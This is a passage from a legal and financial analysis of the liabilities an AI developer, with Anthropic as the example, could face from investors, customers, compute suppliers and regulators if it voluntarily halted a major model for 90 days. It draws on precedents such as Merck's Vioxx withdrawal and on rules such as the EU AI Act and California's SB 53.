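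The most awkward case is a result that existed before the offering but had not reached the executives. Perhaps a researcher recorded it on November 10 and her manager read it in December. Nobody would have intended to deceive investors, so a fraud claim would probably fail. The company could still be liable under Section 11 if the omission made the prospectus misleading. To avoid liability themselves, its directors would have to show that they had asked reasonable questions about safety before the offering. A board preparing for an IPO should ask the safety team for its unresolved concerns shortly before the registration statement takes effect, and keep a record of the answer.

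To defend the halt under Delaware law, directors want to show that they took the danger seriously and studied it for some time. But if that study began before the offering, investors will use the same papers to argue that the company should have disclosed the danger. Directors should not respond by delaying the halt, because each day of delay adds people who bought shares without knowing about the problem.

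### Telling the market promptly

American law does not require listed companies to publish all material information immediately. The SEC requires a report within four business days of certain events, such as the end of a major contract or the departure of a director, but suspending a product is not one of them. Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, has a broader rule that requires its companies, except in unusual circumstances, to promptly disclose material information that they would reasonably expect to affect the value of their shares. The exchange can discipline a company that breaks this rule, but investors generally cannot sue over it.

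A company could hardly keep the 90-day halt secret for four days, since customers would notice within minutes. It should publish an announcement as it switches the model off, and must not brief favoured investors or analysts first. Companies with shares listed in the European Union or Britain face stricter rules. They must disclose inside information as soon as possible, and may delay only if they have a legitimate reason, can keep the information confidential and would not mislead the public.

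The Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995 protects forward-looking statements in the announcement, such as forecasts and plans, if the company identifies them as such and adds meaningful warnings. Even without warnings, an investor must prove that the speaker knew the forecast was false. "We expect to restore the model within 90 days" would be protected if the company added that the investigation might take longer or find that the model could not safely return. The Act would not protect "We have found no evidence of danger", because that statement describes the present. In the 90-day example, it would also be untrue.

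This statutory protection does not cover statements made in connection with an initial public offering, so Anthropic cannot use it for predictions in its prospectus. Judges may still find that detailed warnings kept a prediction from misleading anyone.

### Anthropic's promises to pause, 2023 to 2026

Anthropic published its first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy sorted models into levels by how dangerous their capabilities were and set safeguards for each level. In it, Anthropic committed to pausing the training of more powerful models, or delaying their release, if it became able to build them before it could make them safe.

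In the policy, Anthropic promised less about models already on sale. If one turned out to be more capable than the tests had shown, the company would stop offering it to new customers and check how existing customers were using it. It expected to have to withdraw a model completely only rarely.

Version 2.0, from October 2024, came closer to a promise to halt. If a model needed stronger safeguards than Anthropic could provide, and temporary measures were not good enough, the company would "de-deploy" it and offer a less capable model until the safeguards were ready. But Anthropic also said it might lower its required safeguards if a competitor reached the same capabilities without equivalent protection. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* traces a similar reservation to the 2023 policy. The essay adds that SaferAI, which grades developers' risk management, cut Anthropic's score from 2.2 to 1.9 within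 a week of the 2024 revision because the company had replaced measurable limits with vaguer ones.

On February 24, 2026, version 3.0 removed the commitment to pause. *The Trillion-Dollar Pause* lists its replacements: a roadmap of ambitious but nonbinding goals, regular risk reports, outside review in some cases, and recommendations for the whole industry. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it no longer made sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". TIME also reported that the new policy kept a much narrower promise to delay development if Anthropic's leaders believed both that the company led its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant.

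The essay argues that Anthropic loosened its commitments as its valuation rose. The dates fit, but they do not show that investors caused the changes, and Kaplan's explanation is also plausible. A company that stops alone may lose its customers to less careful rivals.

A claim based on the old promise is nearly hopeless for people who bought shares in November, because Anthropic had publicly dropped the promise in the revision almost nine months earlier. Investors who bought privately in 2024 might say they relied on the promise, but they would have to prove that the company never meant to keep it. Most would also struggle to show a loss, because the shares have risen so much.

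On the day of the listing, Dario Amodei made a new promise. NPR quotes him as saying Anthropic would pace the training and deployment of its systems, "taking as long as is necessary to have confidence that they are safe". He added that the company would not bend to business or political pressure. This promise was more absolute than Anthropic's written policy because it made no exception for what competitors might do.

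The registration statement had taken effect the day before, so the speech was not part of it. An investor could still cite the speech in a fraud suit. The investor might also argue that the protection for forward-looking statements does not cover the speech, because Amodei gave it in connection with an IPO that did not close until the following day. No court seems to have considered that argument for a speech like this one.

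### When a broken promise is fraud

Breaking a promise to pause is not automatically fraud, because liability depends on whether the statement was misleading when the company made it. Investors' two main arguments are that the executives never intended to keep the promise and that the company claimed to be following its policy when it was not. The second is usually easier to prove because it concerns what the company was doing at the time.

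Suppose an AI company announces that it withdraws any model that a particular test shows can help make weapons. The test shows that one of its models can, but the company keeps selling it, and the chief executive tells investors that all its products comply with the policy. If a disaster later reveals this and the share price collapses, investors can point to a precise statement, a test result that contradicts it, and a loss.

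Investors who sued would have a much weaker case if the company had said only that it took safety seriously. Courts treat such statements as too vague for a reasonable investor to rely on. Google included its motto, "Don't be evil", in its 2004 prospectus, and the Associated Press notes that the words were not legally binding. Hewlett-Packard publicly promoted its high ethical standards before its chief executive broke the company's ethics code. In 2017 the federal appeals court that covers California rejected a suit against the company, and the judges described such a code as "inherently aspirational".

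Safety claims carry more legal risk when a company supports them with specific facts. Massey Energy, whose mine explosion led to the shareholder litigation described earlier, had told investors that safety came first and published accident rates that looked better than average. Investors alleged that the rates were misleading. A federal judge let their case proceed in 2012, and it settled for $265 million.

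Amodei's promise falls between these examples. "As long as is necessary" sets no deadline or test. But he also said the company would have confidence that its systems were safe, and internal messages can reveal whether it did. The Supreme Court held in *Omnicare* (2015) that a sincere opinion in a registration statement can still mislead if the speaker leaves out important facts about its basis. A lawyer could try the same argument here if executives had told one another that nobody knew whether the model was safe.

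The law therefore gives companies a reason to promise less. The more detailed a commitment to halt is, the easier it is for outsiders to check whether the company has kept it and for investors to sue if it has not. A company that wants to make a specific promise can reduce the risk by stating its exceptions, checking its compliance regularly, and announcing any change before acting on it.

### Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx

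The closest precedent for a voluntary halt followed by a large investor suit is the drug company Merck's withdrawal of Vioxx, a painkiller sold mainly to people with arthritis. Vioxx brought in about $2.5 billion in 2003, roughly 11% of Merck's sales. In September 2004 Merck learned that patients in a clinical trial who took the drug for more than 18 months had more heart attacks and strokes than those who took a placebo. It withdrew Vioxx worldwide about a week later, on September 30.

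Regulators had not ordered the withdrawal. Merck's chief executive, Raymond Gilmartin, said the company could probably have kept selling the drug with a new warning, but that withdrawal was the responsible choice because patients had alternatives. Merck's shares fell 27% that day, from about $45 to $33, erasing roughly $27 billion of market value.

Investors first sued in November 2003, almost 11 months before the withdrawal, over Merck's explanation of a trial from 2000. Patients taking Vioxx in that trial had more heart attacks than those taking naproxen, an older painkiller. Merck had suggested that the difference arose because naproxen protected the heart. Investors alleged that the company knew this explanation had little support and that Vioxx itself might be dangerous.

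Merck argued that the investors had sued too late, but the Supreme Court allowed the case to continue in 2010. In 2016, the company agreed to a settlement of $830 million plus legal fees, for a total of about $1.06 billion, or 4% of the market value Merck lost on the day of the withdrawal.

The withdrawal still mattered to the case because it helped investors show a loss. They argued that the share price had not reflected the true risk for years, and that it fell when Merck revealed that risk. If an AI company's share price fell after it halted a product, investors could similarly allege that its earlier reassurances were false and use the drop to show their losses.

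Investors did not base their case on the claim that Merck should have kept selling Vioxx, although they might have found experts to support it. In February 2005 a panel advising the US drug regulator voted 17 to 15 that the drug could return to the market, but Merck never brought it back.

A 90-day halt would probably cost less than Merck's withdrawal did. Merck gave up its drug permanently, and investors expected thousands of injury claims, which Merck later agreed to settle for $4.85 billion. In the example, nobody outside the AI company has been harmed yet. If the company halts its model before anyone is, and has not reassured investors in the meantime, a plaintiff will have a much weaker case.

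### Cruise's robotaxis

Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, is a weaker comparison but involves AI. On October 2, 2023, a car struck a pedestrian in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which hit her, stopped, and then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits on October 24. Two days later, Cruise voluntarily paused its driverless service in the rest of the country.

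Cruise was losing billions of dollars and had little revenue, so the pause did not halt a profitable product, and the company's most important market was already closed to it. But that December, investors filed a suit similar to the one against Merck, alleging that GM and Cruise had exaggerated how safe and autonomous the cars were.

California's regulator also accused Cruise of failing to show it the part of the video in which the car dragged the woman. Cruise disputed that account, but in November 2024 it admitted giving federal regulators a false report that left out the dragging, and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine.

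## Claims by customers, subscribers and compute suppliers

A customer only has to show that the company broke a promise, whereas an investor has to show that the company misled her. If the company owed a bank access to the halted model, it has breached the contract even if its intentions were good and the danger was real. What the bank can recover depends mostly on the contract's wording, and AI developers promise very little in their standard contracts.

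### What the standard terms allow

Anthropic's *Commercial Terms of Service* apply to businesses that connect their own software to Claude. They let customers use "the Services" but do not promise that any particular model will be available. A customer who loses one model but can still use the others may struggle to identify a term that Anthropic has broken.

The suspension clause would be the company's most obvious defence, but it is poorly suited to a voluntary halt. Anthropic's clause lets it suspend access if it reasonably believes there is "a risk to or attack on any of the Services". A model that might help someone make a weapon endangers the public, but not necessarily the service. The clause fits better if tests suggest that the model could damage the company's own systems.

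Anthropic may also suspend access if continuing would materially increase its costs. If engineers decide that the model is safe only when people check its answers, the company could argue that selling it safely has become much more expensive. If the clause covers a suspension, Anthropic accepts no liability for the losses it causes.

OpenAI's business terms of late 2023 were more useful to a board considering a halt because they also let the company suspend access to prevent a credible risk of harm to third parties. A developer that might halt a model should want similar wording in all its contracts.

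Anthropic can also end the whole contract for any reason on 30 days' notice. It is unlikely to want to do this to customers who still buy its other models, but the right limits what they can claim. Courts often reason that a customer could count on service only for the notice period, so a customer who proves a breach might recover for only 30 days of a 90-day halt.

Developers also make some promises about notice when they retire old models. Anthropic has promised in its developer documentation to give at least 60 days' notice for publicly released models. But under its commercial terms, the entire agreement consists of those terms and the documents they incorporate. The terms do not name the retirement policy, so a customer might be unable to enforce it. Google Cloud's standard terms require 12 months' notice before Google discontinues a service without a similar replacement, with exceptions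 that include material security risks. Neither promise clearly covers a planned 90-day suspension of a model.

Anthropic's standard terms do not guarantee uptime. They offer the service "as available" and disclaim any promise that it will run without interruption. Google Cloud, by contrast, sets uptime targets for many services and gives customers credits when it misses them. These credits usually cover only part of a month's bill and are the customer's only remedy for the outage.

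Even a customer who proves a breach will recover little. Suppose a software firm paid Anthropic $2 million over the past year for a model that powers its main product. During the halt, it loses $5 million in profit and spends $500,000 switching to a rival's model. Anthropic's terms exclude both losses and cap any remaining damages at the fees paid in the previous 12 months, here $2 million. The firm pays by usage, so it isn't charged for the model during the halt and has almost nothing left to claim.

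A customer might argue that a damages cap should not apply when the company broke the contract on purpose. California law, which governs Anthropic's standard terms for customers outside Europe, does not let a company limit its liability for fraud or other willful wrongs. But in *New England Country Foods v. VanLaw Food Products* (2025), the California Supreme Court held that this rule does not prevent companies from limiting damages for a pure breach of contract. The cap would probably still apply if the company halted the product deliberately, unless it had also deceived the customer or violated some other legal duty.

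Anthropic's terms also require the two sides to spend up to 45 days, half the length of the halt, trying to settle before a customer can go to arbitration. The arbitration takes place in San Francisco, or in Dublin if the customer is based in the European Economic Area, Switzerland or the UK. Customers cannot join a class action.

The terms let a customer ask for an injunction, here an order to restore the model. Judges usually refuse an injunction if money would be an adequate remedy. A customer could reply that money is inadequate because the contract excludes liability for its main losses. The English Court of Appeal accepted that argument in *AB v. CD* (2014). But that case concerned an online trading platform, and a judge would be much more reluctant to order the sale of something its maker thinks may be dangerous.

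### Negotiated contracts and cloud resellers

Large customers often negotiate their own terms, and most of these contracts are not public. A bank might have secured guaranteed access to a named model, reserved capacity, a higher damages cap or help moving to another supplier. Before a board votes on a halt, it should ask the company's lawyers which customers have such promises and how much they could claim.

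Most of Anthropic's business customers have made few commitments to it. Kahn (2026) reports in *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute* that about $13.1 billion of the company's $16.28 billion revenue in the first half of 2026 came from businesses that pay by use. Many can reduce their use or leave with little or no notice. Buying from a competitor is therefore much simpler for an angry customer than going to arbitration.

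Anthropic has been moving large customers onto multi-year contracts with minimum payments, in exchange for lower prices. According to Kahn, in June 2026 it had about $10.8 billion of contracted revenue that it had not yet earned. A halt could put some of that money at risk even if no one sued the company, because a customer who signed up for the halted model could stop paying and argue that the company broke the contract first.

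Some customers buy Claude through a cloud company. Anthropic had separate terms for customers who used it through Vertex, Google's AI platform (Anthropic, 2024). After a halt, these customers would have to work out whether the developer or the cloud company had promised them access. The cloud company might also claim for its own lost sales, but its agreement with the developer is usually confidential.

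### Why force majeure fits a halt badly

Many contracts include a force majeure clause, which excuses a party that cannot perform because of events it could not control, such as a war or an earthquake. Anthropic's clause covers failures caused by "circumstances beyond its reasonable control".

In the 90-day example, the model works and the company has the staff and computers to run it. Customers lose access because the board voted to switch it off. The company could argue that the danger, rather than the vote, was the circumstance beyond its control. But the company built the model, and three months of tests might show there was no serious danger.

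In *Butler v. Nepple* (1960), the California Supreme Court refused to excuse an oil company that blamed a steel strike for its failure to drill, because it could have obtained steel at a higher price. The court explained that extra expense excuses a company only if the difficulty, cost or injury would be extreme and unreasonable. A developer with strong evidence that its model could kill many people might meet that standard, but probably not if its own researchers dispute the evidence.

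A developer's past warnings make the defence even harder. Courts are less willing to excuse a company's failure to perform when it foresaw the event that caused the failure and could have covered it in the contract. Anthropic has discussed withdrawing dangerous models since its 2023 policy, so its customers could ask why their contracts did not clearly reserve its right to withdraw them.

A court might also refuse to enforce a promise to keep selling a model if continued sales would plainly endanger the public. This argument, too, needs better evidence than the board in the example has. The company is safer relying on its narrow promises and the damages cap.

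### The withdrawal of June 2026

The nearest real test of customers' reactions began on June 12, 2026. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic said it received the government's letter that afternoon. The order barred all foreign nationals, including those who worked for Anthropic, from using two models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. To be sure of complying, the company disabled both models for everyone and left its other models on sale. Customers had been using Fable 5 for only three days.

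A company can excuse a withdrawal much more easily if the government ordered it, because it then has defenses that don't apply when the board acts on its own judgment. Anthropic's terms let it suspend service if it reasonably believes that the law prohibits providing it, and a sudden order is plausibly force majeure. California's Civil Code also excuses a party when the law prevents it from performing, even if the contract says otherwise.

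The order did not prohibit Anthropic from serving US citizens, so American customers could argue that the company had chosen to cut them off. Anthropic could answer that it had no reliable way to separate them from everyone else that evening. The words "reasonably believes" in its suspension clause would help its case, but the customers' argument would be stronger if the company had made no effort to restore their access in the following weeks.

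A request from an official falls between an order and a free choice. In the 1960s the aircraft maker McDonnell Douglas delivered dozens of jets late to Eastern Air Lines, partly because officials had informally pressed it to prioritize military production for the Vietnam War. A federal appeals court held in 1976 that such pressure could excuse the delays under that contract even without a formal order. A company that suspends a model at an official's request should keep a record of who asked, when, and what the official said would happen if it refused.

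Anthropic offered its subscribers refunds. 新智元's *Fable 5被禁，Anthropic开始退钱了* (2026), an article from a Chinese technology outlet, reports that subscribers had until June 20 to apply and had to cancel through a browser on a computer. Those who had subscribed through Apple had to ask Apple instead. Many users who had paid $220 complained that they could get back only half. Anthropic's support page *Request a refund for a paid Claude plan* says that the company reduces refunds according to use, which may explain the partial refunds.

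The models returned on July 1 with new limits for subscribers. *Anthropic extends Claude Fable 5 access to July 19 amid user backlash* (Free Press Journal, 2026) reports that subscribers could spend only half of their weekly usage allowance on Fable 5, and that this access was due to end on July 7.

Android Authority's *Fable 5's second act on Claude ends today* (2026) emphasised that the planned July cut-off was Anthropic's own choice. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and was not responding to a danger, so the cut-off was not a halt, but it did test how customers react when a company voluntarily takes away a model. After complaints, Anthropic postponed the deadline to July 12 and then to July 19.

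Anthropic eventually kept Fable 5 in its more expensive plans. Subscribers on cheaper plans had to pay for each use and received a one-time $100 credit, according to Willison's *Claude make Fable 5 permanent* (2026). Willison thought competition from a new OpenAI model had made the original plan untenable. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 one-time free credits promotion* (2026) says subscribers could spend the credit on any of its models. A company that halts a model could make the same offer, which would cost less than cash refunds and encourage customers to try its other products.

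Subscribers did sue Anthropic that June, but for allegedly exaggerating how much they could use its $200-a-month plan, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by MEXC (2026), a cryptocurrency exchange that also publishes news. Marketing may also be where a company is most exposed to claims after a halt. If it advertised a subscription mainly by naming its best model, customers who subscribed shortly before the model disappeared could argue that it misled them.

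### Subscribers' rights under consumer law

Individual subscribers have different contracts from businesses. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) cover Claude.ai and its paid plans. ConductAtlas' *Provision record*, an archived record of company terms, quotes a clause in which Anthropic denies liability for "any suspension or discontinuation of the Services". The commercial terms contain no such clause, so it presumably comes from the consumer terms. OpenAI's consumer terms of December 2024, by contrast, promised advance notice and a refund of unused prepayments if the company discontinued its services.

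American consumers who lose a feature they paid for usually sue over how the company advertised it. Sony originally sold its PlayStation 3 console with the ability to run other operating systems, such as Linux, but removed this feature in a 2010 software update, citing security concerns. Buyers who refused the update lost access to Sony's online network. Sony settled the resulting class action in 2018 for $3.75 million, although it had sold millions of the consoles.

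The Sony case resembles a voluntary halt because Sony removed part of a working product and gave safety as its reason. But console owners had paid the full price years earlier, while an AI subscriber can usually cancel at the end of the month. The subscriber's loss may be no more than $20 or $200, and a contract that requires individual arbitration can make a valid claim too small to be worth pursuing.

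European consumers have stronger rights. Anthropic has separate terms for consumers in the European Economic Area and Switzerland. Under the EU's unfair-terms directive, a court can disregard a clause that excludes a company's liability for failing to perform, or one that lets the company change the service without a valid reason stated in the contract.

Under the EU's 2019 directive on digital content and services, a company may change a service that people have paid for only if the contract allows the change and gives a valid reason for it, and the company informs customers clearly. If the change makes the service more than slightly worse, the company must also warn customers in advance, and they can cancel free of charge within 30 days and recover what they paid for the remaining period.

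Suppose a subscriber in France pays €1,200 for a year, and after three months the company halts the model she mainly uses. If she cancels, she should get back about €900. If she stays and the company did not follow the rules on changes, she can ask for a lower price for the months when the model was off. The company cannot exclude these rights in its terms. Consumer organisations in the EU can also sue on behalf of large groups, so the small size of each loss protects the company less than it does in the United States.

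A serious safety concern looks like a valid reason for a change if the contract mentions it. Switching off a model overnight is harder to reconcile with the duty to warn customers in advance. A company could email subscribers as it makes the change, offer refunds without waiting for complaints, and argue that a longer notice period would have prolonged the danger.

In the UK, the Consumer Rights Act 2015 requires digital content to match its description and restricts unfair terms. A subscriber whose plan named the halted model would have a better claim than one whose plan offered access to "our latest models".

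### Take-or-pay contracts for computing

The company's computing bills continue during a halt. AI developers reserve capacity years ahead, often through take-or-pay contracts, under which the buyer pays whether or not it uses the capacity. These contracts help suppliers finance data centres, because lenders can count on the payments. The buyer bears the risk that demand will fall.

*Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) reports that Anthropic's amended filing of November 2 lists minimum payments to three cloud companies totalling $276.2 billion. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* gives the terms of Anthropic's contract with SpaceX.

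| Supplier | What Anthropic must pay | Period | How Anthropic could reduce or avoid payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3 billion | April 2026 to July 2033 | It pays the difference if it spends less than the minimum |
| Amazon | At least $110.0 billion | May 2026 to April 2036 | It can cancel only for a serious breach that Amazon fails to correct |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9 billion | November 2026 to June 2033 | It can cancel for Microsoft's breach, or cancel capacity that Microsoft has not delivered |
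| SpaceX | $1.25 billion a month | Until May 2029 | Either side can cancel on 90 days' notice |

None of these exits covers a halt. If Anthropic gave SpaceX notice on the first day of a 90-day halt, it would pay for the whole halt and then lose the capacity when the model came back. The Google and Amazon minimums may be more flexible, because if the contracts measure spending over several years, Anthropic could spend less during the halt and make up the difference later.

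When demand for natural gas fell in the 1980s, pipeline companies tried to avoid paying for the minimum quantities they had promised to buy under take-or-pay contracts. American courts mostly enforced those contracts. Courts generally treat the payment as one of two ways to perform the contract, not as compensation for breaking it, so a supplier can claim the full minimum without proving that it lost that much.

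In 1985 a federal appeals court excused a New Mexico potash producer from its minimum payments for gas because new air-pollution rules had led it to stop using its gas-burning equipment. An AI company acting under government orders could make a similar argument if its contract had suitable wording, but a company that halted a model voluntarily would be closer to the pipelines that no longer wanted the gas.

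Compute suppliers would have no grounds to sue as long as the company paid. If it asked for more time, some might well agree. Anthropic announced that Google, Microsoft and five chip companies were the buyers in the $26 billion private placement. As shareholders, they would lose money if they forced a valuable customer into a crisis over one late payment.

### What a 90-day halt would cost

Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's third-quarter revenue at $16.8 billion, or about $183 million a day. Sean gives $16.96 billion, from the amended filing. On either figure, losing 40% of revenue for 90 days would cost about $6.6 billion, slightly less than the $6.7 billion used earlier because the quarter had 92 days. If half of the halted product's use moved to the company's other models at similar prices, the loss would be about $3.3 billion.

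Anthropic could easily afford this loss. According to Sean, its amended filing showed $131.9 billion in cash and short-term investments. The share offering and the private placement then raised about $117.6 billion before costs. Together that is nearly $250 billion, less whatever the company has spent since. The larger estimate of the loss is under 3% of that amount.

The computing commitments are much larger but stretch over almost two decades. They were roughly $800 billion in the first public filing, and EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) reports that a November 10 amendment raised the total to $900.9 billion. Of that, $70.7 billion is due in the 12 months from the end of September 2026, and about half of the total is due before the end of 2030. If the first year's payments were spread evenly, about $17.4 billion would be due during the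 halt.

| Over 90 days | All the halted use is lost | Half moves to other models |
|---|---|---|
| Lost revenue | $6.6 billion | $3.3 billion |
| Remaining revenue | $10.0 billion | $13.3 billion |
| Commitments falling due | $17.4 billion | $17.4 billion |
| Amount these commitments exceed revenue by | $7.4 billion | $4.1 billion |

The company would have to cover the shortfall in the last row, plus salaries and other costs, from its savings. But the halt would cause only part of the shortfall, because even without the halt, revenue would be about $16.6 billion, slightly less than the commitments falling due.

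Relatively little of the computing capacity would sit idle. Kahn reports that Anthropic spent $2.4 billion on serving customers in the first half of the year and $9.7 billion on computing for research and development. Serving customers cost about 15 cents for each dollar of revenue. At that rate, the capacity needed for $6.6 billion of sales would cost about $1 billion, and the company could use some of it to investigate the halted model or train the next one.

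Refunds would add little to these figures. If individual subscriptions bring in about a fifth of revenue and depend on the halted model as heavily as business sales do, refunding their share for the full 90 days would cost about $1.3 billion, most of which is already included in the $6.6 billion. The extra cost would come from annual subscribers who cancel and recover payments for later months.

Losing customers permanently would matter far more than arbitration claims. At the third-quarter rate, 40% of Anthropic's revenue is about $27 billion a year. If a quarter of that business stayed with competitors, the company would lose almost $7 billion in revenue a year, more than the cost of the halt. A board worried about cost should focus more on keeping customers than on defending those claims. It could give customers a date for the next decision, help them switch to another of the company's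 models, and offer credits it does not strictly owe.

A company with smaller reserves might be unable to pay its suppliers. Suppose a developer has $500 million in the bank, owes suppliers $2 billion during the halt and had expected $2.2 billion in revenue over the same period. Losing 40% of its sales would reduce revenue to $1.32 billion, and it could not pay its suppliers in full even if it paid them before its staff. Its directors would have to consider whether the halt could bankrupt the company. They could reduce that risk by negotiating the right to postpone payments in advance of the halt.

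According to EconoTimes, Dario Amodei told a conference in December 2025 that Anthropic plans its computing purchases around a low-growth scenario, near the tenth percentile of its forecasts, so that it can pay its bills if demand is weak. A company that plans this cautiously may also be able to afford a halt, although a halt during a year of weak demand would use up the same reserves faster.

### When a director could owe a customer money

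The company normally pays the damages for breaching its contracts. A deliberate breach of contract is not automatically a breach of the directors' fiduciary duties. Delaware directors may decide that the company is better off breaking a contract and paying damages than performing it.

A customer whose contract is broken can sometimes sue the person who induced the breach. The rule comes from *Lumley v. Gye* (1853), in which a London theatre manager persuaded an opera singer to abandon her contract with a rival theatre. To use it against a director, a customer must show that the director knew about the contract and meant the company to break it. The claim fails if the halt did not breach the contract.

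Directors who vote to break a company's contract have a further defence against personal liability. A company can act only through people, and its separate legal identity would not protect directors if they had to pay personally whenever they voted for a breach. American courts therefore generally shield directors who act within their authority and for the company's benefit. English courts apply a similar rule to directors who act in good faith towards the company.

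The English rule did not protect the director and company secretary in *Antuzis v. DJ Houghton* (2019). They had made a British company underpay and mistreat Lithuanian workers who caught chickens for it, knowing this was unlawful. The workers sued, and the High Court held both officers personally liable for inducing the company to break the workers' contracts, because they had not honestly been acting in the company's interests.

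A director runs a real risk of personal liability to a customer if she supports the halt to send that customer to a rival she partly owns, or to settle a private quarrel with the customer. The risk is lower if she votes for the halt out of concern for the public. The customer would also have a financial reason to sue her instead of the company. Anthropic's damages cap protects the company, its affiliates and its licensors but does not mention directors, so she might face a claim for all the customer's lost profits.

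A director can also be liable for her own statements. If she assures a hospital that the model will stay available for at least a year, while knowing that the board will vote the next day on suspending it, the hospital could sue her for fraud. Directors and executives who know that a halt is under discussion should not give such assurances in sales meetings.

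## Regulators, government pressure and competition law

Customers and investors sue over what the company promised or told them, but governments can also impose duties it never agreed to. A statute might require the board in the 90-day example to halt its model, which would leave the directors with little to justify, or it might penalise the company for cutting off people who depend on the model. Competition law matters if rivals halt their models too.

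### When the law requires a halt

The European Union's AI Act comes closest to requiring a halt. It places extra duties on providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk". A model is presumed to pose such risk if its training used more than 10^25 computing operations. Article 55 requires these providers to assess and reduce the serious risks their models could create in the EU, and to report serious incidents and possible corrective measures to the European Commission's AI Office without undue delay.

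Under Article 93, the Commission can request that a provider restrict, withdraw or recall a model, although Article 55 sets no level of danger at which a model must come off the market. Since August 2, 2026, the Commission has been able to fine a provider that ignores such a request up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company that had a turnover of $60 billion in its previous financial year, the maximum fine would be $1.8 billion.

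Before making a request, the Commission may open a "structured dialogue" with the provider. If the provider offers measures to reduce the risk, the Commission can make the offer legally binding and close the matter. A board should be careful about offering a voluntary 90-day suspension in these talks, because once the Commission had made it binding, the company could not end it on day 60 even if new test results were reassuring.

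Many developers have also accepted more specific duties. Independent experts drafted a code of practice for general-purpose models, which the Commission endorsed in August 2025 as a way for companies to show that they comply with the Act. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed it, and Meta refused. Signatories must decide in advance how much systemic risk they will accept, leaving a safety margin for uncertainty. If a model's risk exceeds that level, they must reduce it, if necessary by restricting or withdrawing the model.

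For a signatory, the disputed test results in the 90-day example could therefore be enough to require action, since the safety margin exists for cases where the evidence is unclear. But the company might be able to reduce the risk with a new filter or closer monitoring, and a halt counts as compliance only if no milder measure would work.

The Act's clearest rule on corrective action, Article 20, applies to high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants or scores borrowers. A provider that has reason to think its system breaks the Act's rules must immediately fix, disable, withdraw or recall it. In November 2025, the Commission proposed postponing most of the high-risk rules, which were originally due to apply from August 2026. Even when these rules apply, the developer of a general-purpose model is not automatically the provider of every hiring tool that customers build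 with it.

EU law also covers only the EU market. If the Commission requested a withdrawal and the company switched the model off worldwide, the halt would be compliance only within the EU and the board's own choice elsewhere. A shareholder could ask why American customers lost the model too. The directors would have a good answer if the danger was the same everywhere, but they should record that reasoning.

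California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires AI developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish their own frameworks for managing catastrophic risks and to follow them. These include the risk that a model, in a single incident, contributes to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion of damage. The law applies only to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, so a dangerous model trained with less computing power could fall outside it.

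SB 53 does not let California officials order a model off the market. But if a company's published framework commits it to withdrawing any model that fails a certain test, and its bestselling model fails, the law requires the company to keep that commitment. The company could avoid this by changing the framework, if it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. But a change made after the failed test would look very bad and would not excuse the days the company had already spent ignoring the old version.

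The maximum penalty under SB 53 is $1 million per violation, and only California's attorney general can seek it. That is tiny compared with the $6.6 billion of revenue that a 90-day halt could cost. Directors face a much greater risk under Delaware law, which does not protect a board that knowingly breaks a statute for profit, so a violation that brings a small fine could also lead to a much larger claim against them personally.

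New York nearly went further with its RAISE Act. The version the legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from deploying a frontier model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill that December after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended text drops the prohibition and largely follows California's law, though developers must report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's usual 15 days. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, with penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

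| Situation | Is the halt compliance or a choice? |
|---|---|
| The Commission requests that the company withdraw the model | Compliance in the EU, a choice elsewhere |
| The company has signed the EU code and finds the risk unacceptable, and no milder measure would work | Mostly compliance in the EU |
| The company's framework under SB 53 requires withdrawal after a test that the model has failed | Compliance, unless the company first revises the framework |
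| The tests are disputed and no rule or published commitment covers them | A choice |

American injury law seldom requires a company to recall a product it has already sold. Under the *Restatement (Third) of Torts* (1998), a summary of the law that judges often follow, sellers are liable for not recalling a product only if a government rule required the recall or they began one and carried it out carelessly. This would protect an AI developer less than it protects a toaster manufacturer, whose products are already in customers' kitchens, because the developer runs the model on computers it controls or rents and supplies it afresh with every request. An injured person could therefore argue that the company kept selling a product it knew was dangerous, rather than that it failed to recall one.

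In the 90-day example, no law clearly requires a halt, so the directors are making a choice, although the EU code might leave them fewer alternatives. They can still cite these laws to defend their decision. If they reasonably expected the Commission to request a withdrawal, acting first protected the company's standing with a regulator that can shut it out of one of its largest markets.

### Businesses that need permission to stop

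Some companies cannot end a service without a regulator's permission. Under section 214 of the Communications Act, an American telephone carrier generally needs approval from the Federal Communications Commission before it ends service to a community. Gas pipeline companies need similar approval under the Natural Gas Act.

Officials can make a company keep running something it has decided to close. In May 2025 the US energy secretary ordered the J.H. Campbell coal plant in Michigan to stay open, eight days before its owner had planned to shut it. The order lasted 90 days, and the Department of Energy has renewed it more than once.

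No American law appears to impose a duty to serve on AI developers comparable to that of telephone and gas companies. Those companies usually accepted the duty in return for a protected territory or a public licence, and their customers often had nowhere else to go. An AI developer has no protected territory, and most of its customers can move to a rival within days. The case for a duty to serve would be stronger if hospitals or power grids came to depend on one model that they could not easily replace.

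A lighter rule applies to medicines. American manufacturers of important drugs must tell the Food and Drug Administration six months before they stop making one, or as soon as they can if that is impossible. The agency cannot force them to continue, but it publishes a letter about the failure if they do not give notice. A similar rule for AI would let hospitals and security teams prepare without giving officials a veto over an emergency halt.

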